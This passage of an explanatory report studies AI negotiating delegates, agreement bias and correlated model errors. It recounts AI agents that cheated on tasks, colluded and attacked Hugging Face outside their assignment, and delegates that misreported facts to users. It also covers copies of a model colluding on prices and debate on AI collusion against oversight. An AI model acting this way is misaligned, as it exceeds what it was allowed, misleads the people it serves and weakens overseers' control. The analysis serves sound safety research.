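Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

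The agents could give each other information, so part of this cooperation was an exchange of favours. Exchange cannot explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, since an agent whose run ended with the experiment could not use what the group learned. Other agents recruited volunteers and sometimes pressed them hard, arguing in one case that the result would save "hundreds". One volunteer considered keeping its remaining budget but decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

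The weight calculation helps explain how quite weak regard for others could lead to such a sacrifice. Suppose an act lowers an agent's own payoff by 5 and raises another agent's by 8. The agent must put a weight above 0.625 on the other's payoff for the act to be worthwhile. If the same act raises the payoffs of a hundred agents by 8 each, a weight above 5/800, or 0.00625, is enough.

The volunteers also often had little to lose. Many believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a forbidden answer. One of them, with a large budget left, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still had a chance of success, planned a risky experiment but cancelled it shortly before finishing because it judged that the likely benefit to the group did not justify the danger to its own task. So the agents seem to have given the group some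 weight, but probably much less than they gave their own scores.

The agents may also have treated the assignments they received from other agents as instructions to obey. Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their willingness, though the investigators did not look into it. According to a secondary account by the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI trained a model in May to collaborate with other agents and to be highly persistent. If that training produced the behaviour, the agents' regard for one another was a habit learned for legitimate teamwork that carried over to a group nobody had authorised.

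A shared disposition must be part of the explanation, because about 95% of the agents involved were instances of the same internal research model, and many had tried to cheat before they found the others. One lesson in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is that misalignment arising during a task may be correlated across instances of a model. But contact with the group also changed what the agents did. They took on work for each other, including experiments that would have been pointless for an agent working alone, and hundreds switched to the attack soon after another agent posted a method that worked. This was collusion by the earlier definition, since most of the participants would presumably not have attacked Hugging Face without the others.

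The details of the agents' motives are less certain than the scale of what they did. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 very long transcripts, and a small share of the attackers ran on the same model. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made them look better coordinated than they were.

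The group's benefit was partly imaginary. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their research aimed to defeat that check, but OpenAI had not implemented it. Agents therefore sacrificed their runs to give the others something they did not need, much as a considerate delegate might concede something its counterpart does not want.

### Copies that expect each other to choose alike

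Copies of a model might cooperate without a common goal or any regard for each other. If two agents reason the same way about the same problem, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Each then compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, and picks the better one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Suppose copies of one model set prices for the two sellers described earlier, who share ten customers and have costs of 60. The copies choose only once, so neither can punish the other later. Each can hold its price at 80 or cut it to 75. The table gives the profit of the seller whose agent is choosing.

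| | Other seller holds at 80 | Other seller cuts to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Cut to 75 | 150 | 75 |

Each seller earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both cut and earn 75. But an agent certain that its copy will make the same choice compares 100 for holding the price with 75 for cutting it, so it holds.

Holding can be the better choice even if an agent isn't certain that its copy will choose the same way. Let *q* be the probability that it does. Holding earns 100*q* on average, and cutting earns 75*q* + 150(1 − *q*). Holding is better when 175*q* is more than 150, which means *q* is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The agents then overcharge their customers without exchanging payments, threats or messages.

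Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the agent should take the other price as given and cut its own. Defenders reply that between exact copies the two unequal outcomes never happen, so an agent gains nothing by considering them. Copies of a language model are not exact, since developers usually build some randomness into the model's answers and each copy has its own instructions. Two pricing agents with nearly identical prompts might come close to 0.86. A buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate have opposite instructions, so each would have more reason to doubt that the other will reason as it does.

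Superrationality also works only when each agent has something to gain. Expecting a copy to choose alike can then replace a promise or a threat. The pricing agents hold at 80 because each pursues its owner's profit. In the sale at 80, a delegate that is indifferent to closing has no reason to sign, even if it is sure that its copy will sign too.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed online about whether people can prevent this kind of cooperation. Drexler argued that people could safely use very capable AI systems by giving them separate roles, such as proposing and criticising plans, under conditions that make collusion hard. Yudkowsky answered that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to stop them. Each system could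 model how the others were likely to think and cooperate with those that seemed likely enough to do the same. People could not join in because they cannot model the systems well enough. In his view, the systems don't need similar goals, as long as their goals are not directly opposed.

Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach requires something close to a proof, and that Yudkowsky was assuming systems with goals of their own. He argued that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent that wants an outcome, and that language models are trained mainly to predict text. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thought they could help to build strong defences in advance.

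For delegates, the disagreement is over whether the systems want anything that cooperation would bring them. Yudkowsky's argument assumes agents can get a better outcome by working together, so it does not apply to a delegate with no stake, no common goal and no regard for the other side. It would apply to delegates like the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which wanted passing scores. Those agents, however, needed tens of thousands of messages to cooperate and did not simply infer what the others would do.

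Drexler also warned that copies "collude" in the trivial sense of giving identical answers to identical questions, and that they might support each other's deceptions even when the questions differ. He suggested restricting their communication, rerunning them from saved states to see how they behave under varied conditions, and counting agreement among several copies as one opinion. If the buyer asked a copy of his own delegate to review the sale at 80, he would learn little from its approval. He would learn more from a different model, or from asking the supplier at 75 for a quote.

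## Evidence that AI negotiators lean toward agreement

A shared bias can explain the sale at 80 only if AI delegates lean toward closing deals. Researchers have run tens of thousands of negotiations between language models, and some results look like this bias. Others look more like bad arithmetic or weak bargaining, and in some experiments the models failed to close deals that would have suited both sides.

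### How to measure an agreement bias

A delegate has an agreement bias if it tends to accept or propose deals that its principal would be better off refusing. The clearest sign is accepting an offer worse than the principal's outside option, as when the buyer's delegate knows it could buy from another supplier at 75 but still agrees to pay 80.

A delegate may also concede when holding firm would get a better deal. In the sale that creates value, a buyer's delegate that accepts a price of 88 beats the outside option of 90, but it gives up 8 if the seller would have come down to 80. This kind of concession is harder to test for because the tester has to know what the other side would have done.

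A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of bias by itself, because a delegate may close many deals by finding terms that suit both sides, such as a later delivery in return for a lower price. The tester therefore needs some sales in which the right outcome is no deal.

A delegate may get a poor price because it bargains badly or because it leans toward agreement. Comparing the same model under different conditions helps distinguish the two. If a buyer's delegate gets a price of 80 when urged to hold out and 88 otherwise, it had the skill to get the lower price but didn't use it unprompted.

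A delegate can also sign a bad deal by mistake. Suppose its estimate of its principal's gain is too high by 6 half the time and too low by 6 the other half, and it signs whenever the estimate is above zero. If a deal would lose 5, the delegate signs half the time, because it sometimes estimates a gain of 1. If a deal would gain 5, it refuses half the time, because it sometimes estimates a loss of 1. If the delegate also has a leaning ε of 2 toward closing, it still signs half of the losing deals but never refuses the good one, because even its worst estimate of −1 plus 2 is above zero. A leaning therefore produces more wrong acceptances than wrong refusals, while mistakes without a leaning go equally in both directions.

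### Sales that should not happen

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. They used five models, all since superseded (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3), and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each delegate knew only its own limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In 5,000 of the negotiations the seller's limit was above the buyer's, as in the sale at 80, so the right answer was no deal, because any deal would take at least one side past its limit.

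The delegates nearly always walked away from these hopeless sales. As a buyer, each model paid more than its limit in at most 0.4% of them. As a seller, o3 never accepted less than its limit, while GPT-4.1 did so most often, in 2.3% of them.

Most of the failures also involved one buyer. The published rates imply that the sellers made about 55 losing sales, 50 of them to o3, including all 23 by GPT-4.1 and all 19 by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bergemann and colleagues think that o3's aggressive bargaining pushed weaker sellers into bad deals. A fixed leaning toward agreement would not produce this pattern, because GPT-4.1 would also have given in to other buyers who offered similar prices.

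The models also failed to agree in about 6% of negotiations where some price would have suited both sides, whereas they reached a deal in little more than 1% of those where no price would have. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a sale that suits both sides can fail just because the ten rounds run out, but they give no sign of a strong bias toward agreement.

The instructions may explain part of this restraint. In their prompt, Bergemann and colleagues forbade losing deals and required each delegate to calculate its gain before making or answering an offer. Few ordinary users would write such a prompt. Davidson and colleagues (2024) found that models often accepted offers that were clearly worse than others available to them.

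### Losing contracts and bad arithmetic

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found far more losing deals, almost all among weaker models. They used a standard problem from supply-chain research in which a seller makes a good for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

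Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the game's equilibrium, which describes what two perfectly rational players would do given what each knows. Trade always creates value in this game, so rational players always agree. The models' 98.9% agreement rate across the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations is therefore not evidence of a bias toward agreement.

Contracts that lose money for one side are better evidence of a lean toward agreement, because Liang and Xu had told the delegates to reject them. The three strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never signed one when playing against themselves. The three middle models signed one in 0.6% of negotiations and the three weakest in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. Those two are the only models in the study that do not reason at length before they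 answer. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have all released newer models since.

Most of these contracts look like arithmetic errors. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Suppose demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 50 to resell at 60 each. It might count on selling all 50 for 3,000 and agree to pay 2,500. But demand usually falls short of 50. With the standard deviation of 10 that Liang and Xu assumed, the buyer can expect to sell about 39 units for 2,350, so it loses 150. The seller only has to compare the payment with its cost. Sellers accepted losing contracts in 1.4% of negotiations and buyers in 5.1%. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, where the check was equally easy for both sides, sellers did worse than buyers.

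The 138 losing contracts, compared with only 24 negotiations that ended without a deal, don't by themselves show a leaning toward agreement, because an acceptance ends the talks while a refusal only prolongs them. Suppose a delegate has no such leaning but misjudges its gain by 6, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. If it gets the same offer, with a loss of 5, in three separate rounds and judges it afresh each time, the chance that it signs is 7/8. Mistakes alone can therefore produce many bad acceptances in long negotiations. To detect a leaning, a tester would have to use single offers or count every refusal along the way.

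The stronger models also took longer to reach a deal than they would have if closing one were their only aim. In equilibrium, players agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98, and the three strongest took 3.25. If delay reduces the value of a deal at the rates Liang and Xu set, the models realised only 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

### Conceding too soon

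Models concede more than they need to even when they stay within their limits. In some versions of Liang and Xu's game, delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, which should let the seller take most of the gain. In equilibrium the buyer gets about 13% of it, but the buyers got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the buyers got 71%. The stronger side gave up 20 to 27 percentage points, and all nine models showed this pull toward an even split. A rational opponent would have conceded to a firmer delegate, but another language model that also expects an even split might not have.

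*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people, who played a trading game in groups of three, with groups of language models that played from the same starting positions. Each player begins with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. On their turn, players offer some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two accept or refuse. The people were paid what they gained in one of their two games. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had no winnings to keep, and both are long out of date.

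Qian and colleagues also wrote a program for the game, called a Bayesian agent. It estimates the other players' values, updates the estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. These agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. The Bayesian agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%.

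People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but made different offers. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and their proposals brought them little gain and often a loss. Offering five blue chips for one green chip loses money unless a blue chip is worth only $0.10 to the player, the lowest possible value. The models would have lost nothing by not trading, and nobody had pressed them to make these offers.

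Another possible reading is that a player takes a loss on one trade to set up a better one later. Qian and colleagues left losing trades out of their analysis of missed opportunities because they could not tell what the player intended. Among the profitable trades, GPT-4o often committed its chips too early to take a better offer later. Asking the models to draft several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

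In a consumer-sales experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself by giving the buyer's delegates five different budgets for the same products and telling them to get the lowest price they could. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and was almost nine percentage points larger with the smallest budget than with the largest. When the budget was at or above the retail price, the delegates tended to accept the first price below their budget. Part of the difference may arise because a delegate with a small budget can only close a deal at a deep discount, but the models could evidently bargain harder than they did with large budgets.

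Some delegates with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller's delegate asked for the budget early, the buyer's delegate revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller's delegate then raised its price to match. A delegate may also treat a budget as permission to spend it, in which case the instructions are partly responsible for the overpayment.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegates can use knowledge of the other side. Copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both delegates received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. With this list, a seller's delegate could give way on terms that matter little to the seller and ask for a higher price in return.

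A delegate that knew the other side's priorities mostly made concessions without getting any in return. When only the seller's delegate had the list of priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had any information. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025. Instructing the delegates to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make agreements more efficient.

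The two sides together did slightly better when both had the lists, so the delegates were no worse at finding joint gains. The seller's losses could come from concern for the other side's wishes, or from a simpler confusion in which the model treats a list of someone's preferences in its prompt as a list of things to satisfy.

### Tests of 2026 models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight newer models, most of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models negotiated with copies of themselves in seven different games. In some runs the delegate had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others it could consult a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve any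 deal.

AI delegates working without a user, from only a written description, settled for less than they could get. With a user, the same models earned 13.7% more on average, made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and conceded in smaller steps.

The gains came in the two haggling games, with 35.8% in a game about the price of a single good and 25.9% in a game about dividing $100. The user made no significant difference in the two games where each side valued several items differently, so both could benefit from a trade. The user seems to have made the delegates firmer but no better at finding joint gains.

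Pan and colleagues also tried a user who answered every question with a fixed phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". This user produced no gain, so the delegates did not bargain harder merely because someone was there. A user who spoke properly at the start and then used the fixed phrase produced a 7.0% gain, about half the full gain. Some of the remaining gain may come from the approval step, since an active user could reject a weak deal and send the delegate back to bargain.

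Walking away without a deal earned nothing in these games, so even a poor deal within the user's limits was better. The experiment is therefore evidence that 2026 models concede too soon, but not that they sign deals that leave a principal worse off than no deal. In the supply-chain game, losing contracts had already almost disappeared among the stronger models.

Some delegates also misled the users they represented. One urged its user to accept, saying the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Delegates with a user misreported something to that user in about 13% of negotiations, ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures include errors of every kind, so they don't measure how often delegates talked their users into a deal. But they mean that a user's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the user relies on the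 delegate for the facts.

### Deadlocks and rigid sellers

Some models instead kept negotiating without reaching a decision. Zhu and colleagues stopped any negotiation that reached thirty rounds without a deal or a refusal. Negotiations reached this limit most often when weaker models were buying on small budgets. The buyer's delegate kept asking for a discount after the seller's delegate had named its lowest price, instead of accepting it or walking away.

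Qwen2.5-7B, which deadlocked the most, also broke its limits the most. It exceeded its budget as a buyer at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%, while most other models' rates were below 3%. It so often either deadlocked or accepted deals outside its limits that it looks erratic, and its failures are weak evidence of whether it leans toward agreement.

In the same experiment, OpenAI's o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. But in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five models, o3 had the highest agreement rate, at 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller when a good price existed. A model's apparent willingness to agree can thus vary with the setting, and GPT-4o-mini's results were also mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that it made few sales, earned a high margin on each and almost never exceeded a budget, but in Liang and Xu's game it signed more losing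 contracts than any other model.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people in negotiating the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, as did copies of GPT-4o-mini, so the sellers gave up the whole gain.

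GPT-4o-mini was nevertheless a "rigid" seller by Shah and colleagues' measure. They fitted a curve to each side's offers, found the stretch in which the offers changed fastest, and defined rigidity as the share of the negotiation outside that stretch. As sellers, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 and people scored 0.72, so both made their fastest concessions within about a quarter of the negotiation. A seller can therefore score as rigid and still concede everything, provided it does so quickly.

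Shah and colleagues then varied the strength of each side's outside option and the time pressure on it, in six combinations. A seller with a strong alternative should get a better price than one without. But when the prompt included a description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. GPT-4o-mini's sellers and GPT-4.1-nano's buyers gave in whatever their position. A delegate that ignores its alternatives might sign at 80 because it never compares 80 with 75, even if it has no wish to close.

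### Opponents and directions

If a bias toward agreement comes from the model itself, it should also appear when the model negotiates with a person or a fixed script. Two delegates from different companies can share the bias only if both of their models have it.

| Study | Who the models faced | Did the models behave alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | All five models, including themselves | No, only some sellers made losing sales, mostly to o3 |
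| Qian and colleagues | Copies of themselves | Yes, both made generous offers |
| Liang and Xu | Copies of themselves, and some other models | Yes on even splits, no on losing contracts |
| Zhu and colleagues | All nine models, including themselves | No, weaker models broke their limits much more often |
| Pan and colleagues | Copies of themselves | Mostly, seven of eight earned more with an active user |
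| Shah and colleagues | Copies of themselves | No, some gave in as sellers and one as a buyer |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Copies of themselves | Yes, in both models tested |

The language models in these experiments conceded even though they had no stake beyond the goals in their prompts, so conceding does not require one. It may still depend on the opponent, and none of the experiments set a model against a person or a script. In the chip game, other models usually accepted generous offers, so a model never had to test whether a smaller offer would also be accepted.

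Liang and Xu's review of earlier work mentions two studies involving people. Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found language models more inclined to agree than people are. Chen and Huang (2026) had people bargain as retailers with language models as suppliers. The models behaved much as human suppliers do, but they bargained stably only when their instructions set a minimum profit. A scripted opponent would test for a bias toward agreement more precisely, because it could make the same offers to every model and the tester would know its lowest price in advance.

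The direction of the leaning is less clear than the table suggests, because models can differ in how they treat buyers and sellers and still share a bias toward agreement. When each model in Liang and Xu's experiment bargained with a copy of itself, buyers received 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If a buyer and a seller concede equally, the split does not change, so these shares show which side conceded more but not how much the two conceded in total.

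Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when selling to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The three models signed three losing contracts in 1,440 negotiations with each other, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. This looks like a weakness in Qwen3-Max as a seller, which a buyer from another company could exploit, rather than one that all the models share.

### Training as the cause

Most explanations for the lean toward agreement involve training. Developers train models on conversations where good answers are helpful and avoid friction. They also reward models for completing tasks, and a signed deal looks more complete than a failed negotiation. Qian and colleagues suggest that the lean comes from training on cooperative dialogue, caution when there is no feedback about results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They did not test these influences, and they describe the underlying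 causes as opaque.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the lean toward agreement to pre-training objectives, which they say reward fluency and agreeableness. Tracing agreeableness to pre-training is odd, because a model learns to predict text at that stage and developers mostly reward particular behaviors in later training.

Liang and Xu argue that no single effect of this later training explains their results, because a common tendency to favour buyers would have tilted all three companies' models the same way. That is a good argument against a common tilt toward buyers, but not against a common tendency to concede, which would cancel out in the shares they measured. Their other results are mixed. The stronger models agreed to no losing contracts, although developers train those models to be agreeable too, which suggests that the contracts had more to do with ability. But all nine models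 leaned toward even splits, as one would expect if similar training had caused it.

Of these studies, only the one by Bergemann and colleagues changed a model's training. They first trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. The models then captured roughly twice as large a share of the gain but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 restored the rate of agreement but undid some of the increase in their share. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning taught the models to "close the deal", and attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing offer.

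A simplified version shows how such a reward can work. The training method has the model attempt the same negotiation eight times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

relative score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model is trained with a reward equal to its gain on a profitable deal, and zero for either walking away or signing at a loss. In a negotiation where a good price exists, four attempts close for a gain of 10 and four walk away. The average reward is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the attempts that closed score +1 and the others score −1, and training makes closing more likely. In a negotiation where no good price exists, all eight attempts earn zero whether they sign or not, so they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore strengthens the habit of closing without correcting it when closing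 means a loss.

This makes it plausible that a reward for finished deals can create an agreement bias, but it does not establish that the bias in commercial models arose this way. Bergemann and colleagues used small models, trained them specifically to negotiate, and chose the reward themselves. Some of the extra deals were also ones a principal would want. Liang and Xu point out that tracing the bias to general training would require varying that training while keeping the underlying model the same.

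Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising deals that cross the principal's limit, training against several different opponents, and teaching the model to respect its limits before it learns to maximise its gain. In the simplified version, a penalty of 10 for signing at a loss would be enough to change what the model learns from the hopeless negotiation. If the model signed in four attempts and walked away in four, signing would score −1 and walking away +1.

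## How a shared bias harms principals without any collusion

Suppose a delegate accepts any deal that leaves its principal at most *b* worse off than the outside option would. Here *b* is zero for a faithful delegate and positive for one biased toward agreement.

In the sale at 80, each principal loses 5. If both delegates have a *b* of 6, both accept and the deal closes, but if either has a *b* of zero, it refuses and there is no deal.

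If both delegates have a *b* of 6, the buyer's will pay up to 81 and the seller's will accept as little as 79, so they can settle on any price in that range. The two delegates can agree on a price only if their values of *b* add up to at least 10, the gap between the buyer's alternative at 75 and the seller's at 85. One delegate with a *b* of 10 can therefore make a sale possible even if the other is unbiased, but both principals lose only if both delegates are biased.

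People also accept deals when they would do better to walk away. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes two experiments with a property negotiation in which both sides did best to walk away. In the first experiment, teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people who negotiated alone. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose an option that was bad for them more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". Only the label differed, so some participants seem to have valued agreement for its own sake.

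### The chance that both delegates are biased

A principal may not know whether a delegate is biased. From here on, *p* is the probability that a delegate has a *b* of 6 instead of zero, and *r* is the correlation between the biases of the two delegates in a negotiation, replacing the letters' earlier meanings. If *r* is 0, the two biases are independent, and if *r* is 1, either both delegates are biased or neither is.

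One way to picture values in between is to suppose that with probability *r* the delegates have a common origin, so that a single draw decides for both. Otherwise each gets its own draw. A common draw makes both biased with probability *p*, and separate draws do so with probability *p*². The chance that both are biased is therefore

*r*·*p* + (1 − *r*)·*p*² = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

The result does not depend on this picture, because rearranging the definition of correlation gives the same formula. For two yes-or-no traits that each have probability *p*, the correlation is the chance of both minus *p*², all divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

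With *p* = 0.2 and a joint loss of 10, as in the sale at 80, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both are biased | Expected joint loss per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

The delegates are equally biased in every row, yet the principals lose five times as much in the last row as in the first.

Correlation matters even more when bias is rare. If *p* is 0.01, two unrelated delegates are both biased once in 10,000 negotiations. With a correlation of 0.5, both are biased about 50 times in 10,000. So as developers make bias rarer, most of the remaining joint failures will come from whatever the delegates share.

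The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. It is close to the rate of losing contracts among the three weakest models Liang and Xu tested, but far too high for the strongest.

### Deals that harm only one principal

Correlation between the delegates' biases makes no difference when one principal loses and the other gains. In the sale that creates value, suppose the seller's delegate asks for 93, a price at which the buyer loses 3 and the seller gains 23. The seller's delegate signs whether or not it is biased, so the deal closes whenever the buyer's delegate is biased.

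The buyer's delegate is biased with probability *p*, whatever the correlation *r* between the two delegates' biases. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0, both delegates are biased 4% of the time and only the buyer's is biased 16% of the time. These figures become 12% and 8% when *r* = 0.5, and 20% and zero when *r* = 1. They always add up to 20%, so the buyer's expected loss stays at 0.6.

This calculation takes the price of 93 as given. A seller's delegate that also leans toward agreement might never ask for that much, and the shared bias would then protect the buyer a little.

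In most of the losing deals in the experiments, only one side seems to have lost. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the share of contracts in which the buyer lost and the share in which the seller lost add up to 6.5%. That is also the share in which either party lost, so apparently no contract harmed both. Their game makes such a contract unlikely, because both sides can lose only if the buyer orders far more than it can sell.

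In 200 of the 600 product listings that Bergemann and colleagues used, no price suited both sides, so any sale would harm at least one of them. Sellers made roughly 50 sales to o3 at a loss. At least 46 of these harmed only the seller, because o3 overpaid in at most four of its 1,000 negotiations over those listings. Those sellers would have lost money whether or not o3 shared their weakness.

Correlation between delegates thus adds to the harm only when both principals have better alternatives and the price falls between those alternatives. Delegates that negotiate without first checking who else is in the market would meet such cases more often.

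### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. Writers on computer security and credit scoring used the comparison earlier, but much of the recent work starts from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

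In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly general conditions, for some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both used human evaluators.

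When two firms use the same ranking, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm ranked the wrong person first, its second choice may be wrong for the same reason. An independent ranking gives the second firm a fresh chance to find the best remaining candidate.

Delegates can produce a similar result. Suppose an older model is biased with probability 0.2 and a newer one with probability 0.1. Two principals who use unrelated older models close the sale at 80 with probability 0.04. If both switch to the newer model, and its copies are either all biased or all unbiased, the probability rises to 0.10, even though each delegate is now less likely to be biased.

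One of them could avoid this by keeping the older model. If the two models are unrelated, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But the older model would accept a one-sided offer such as 93 twice as often as the newer one, so he may still prefer to switch.

The older worry about monocultures, that one disease can destroy a whole crop, also applies. If 1,000 such negotiations all use copies of one model that has a 20% chance of being biased, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 bad deals close, for a total loss of 10,000, and an 80% chance that none do. If each delegate were instead biased independently with the same probability, about 40 would close, for a total loss of about 400.

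*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. This result does not automatically carry over to bargaining, because a firm that hires its second choice still hires someone useful, while both parties to the sale at 80 would have done better to walk away.

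### How alike the models' mistakes are

The size of *r* depends on how similar different AI models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

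Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

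The share of identical wrong answers is not the same as *r*, which concerns whether two models fail on the same occasions at all. A closer match is *error consistency*, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used as their starting point. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

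error consistency = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap).

Suppose two delegates are each biased with probability *p* = 0.2, their biases have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, and bias counts as an error. Both are biased 12% of the time and neither is 72% of the time, so the observed overlap is 0.84. If their biases were independent, the overlap would be 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The error consistency is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which equals *r*, as it always does when both delegates have the same *p*.

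Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared 130 models, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Instruction training is also a suspected source of agreement bias, so it may contribute to both, but Goel and colleagues describe the causes of the trend as an open research question.

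Newer papers report correlations for several kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers reasoning problems, *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers questions about images, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge other models' answers. The last column of the table shows what each correlation between different models would mean for the sale at 80 if it also applied to agreement bias and *p* were 0.2.

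| Work | Same model | Same family | Different models | Chance that both delegates are biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | | | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| *Hidden Clones* | | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
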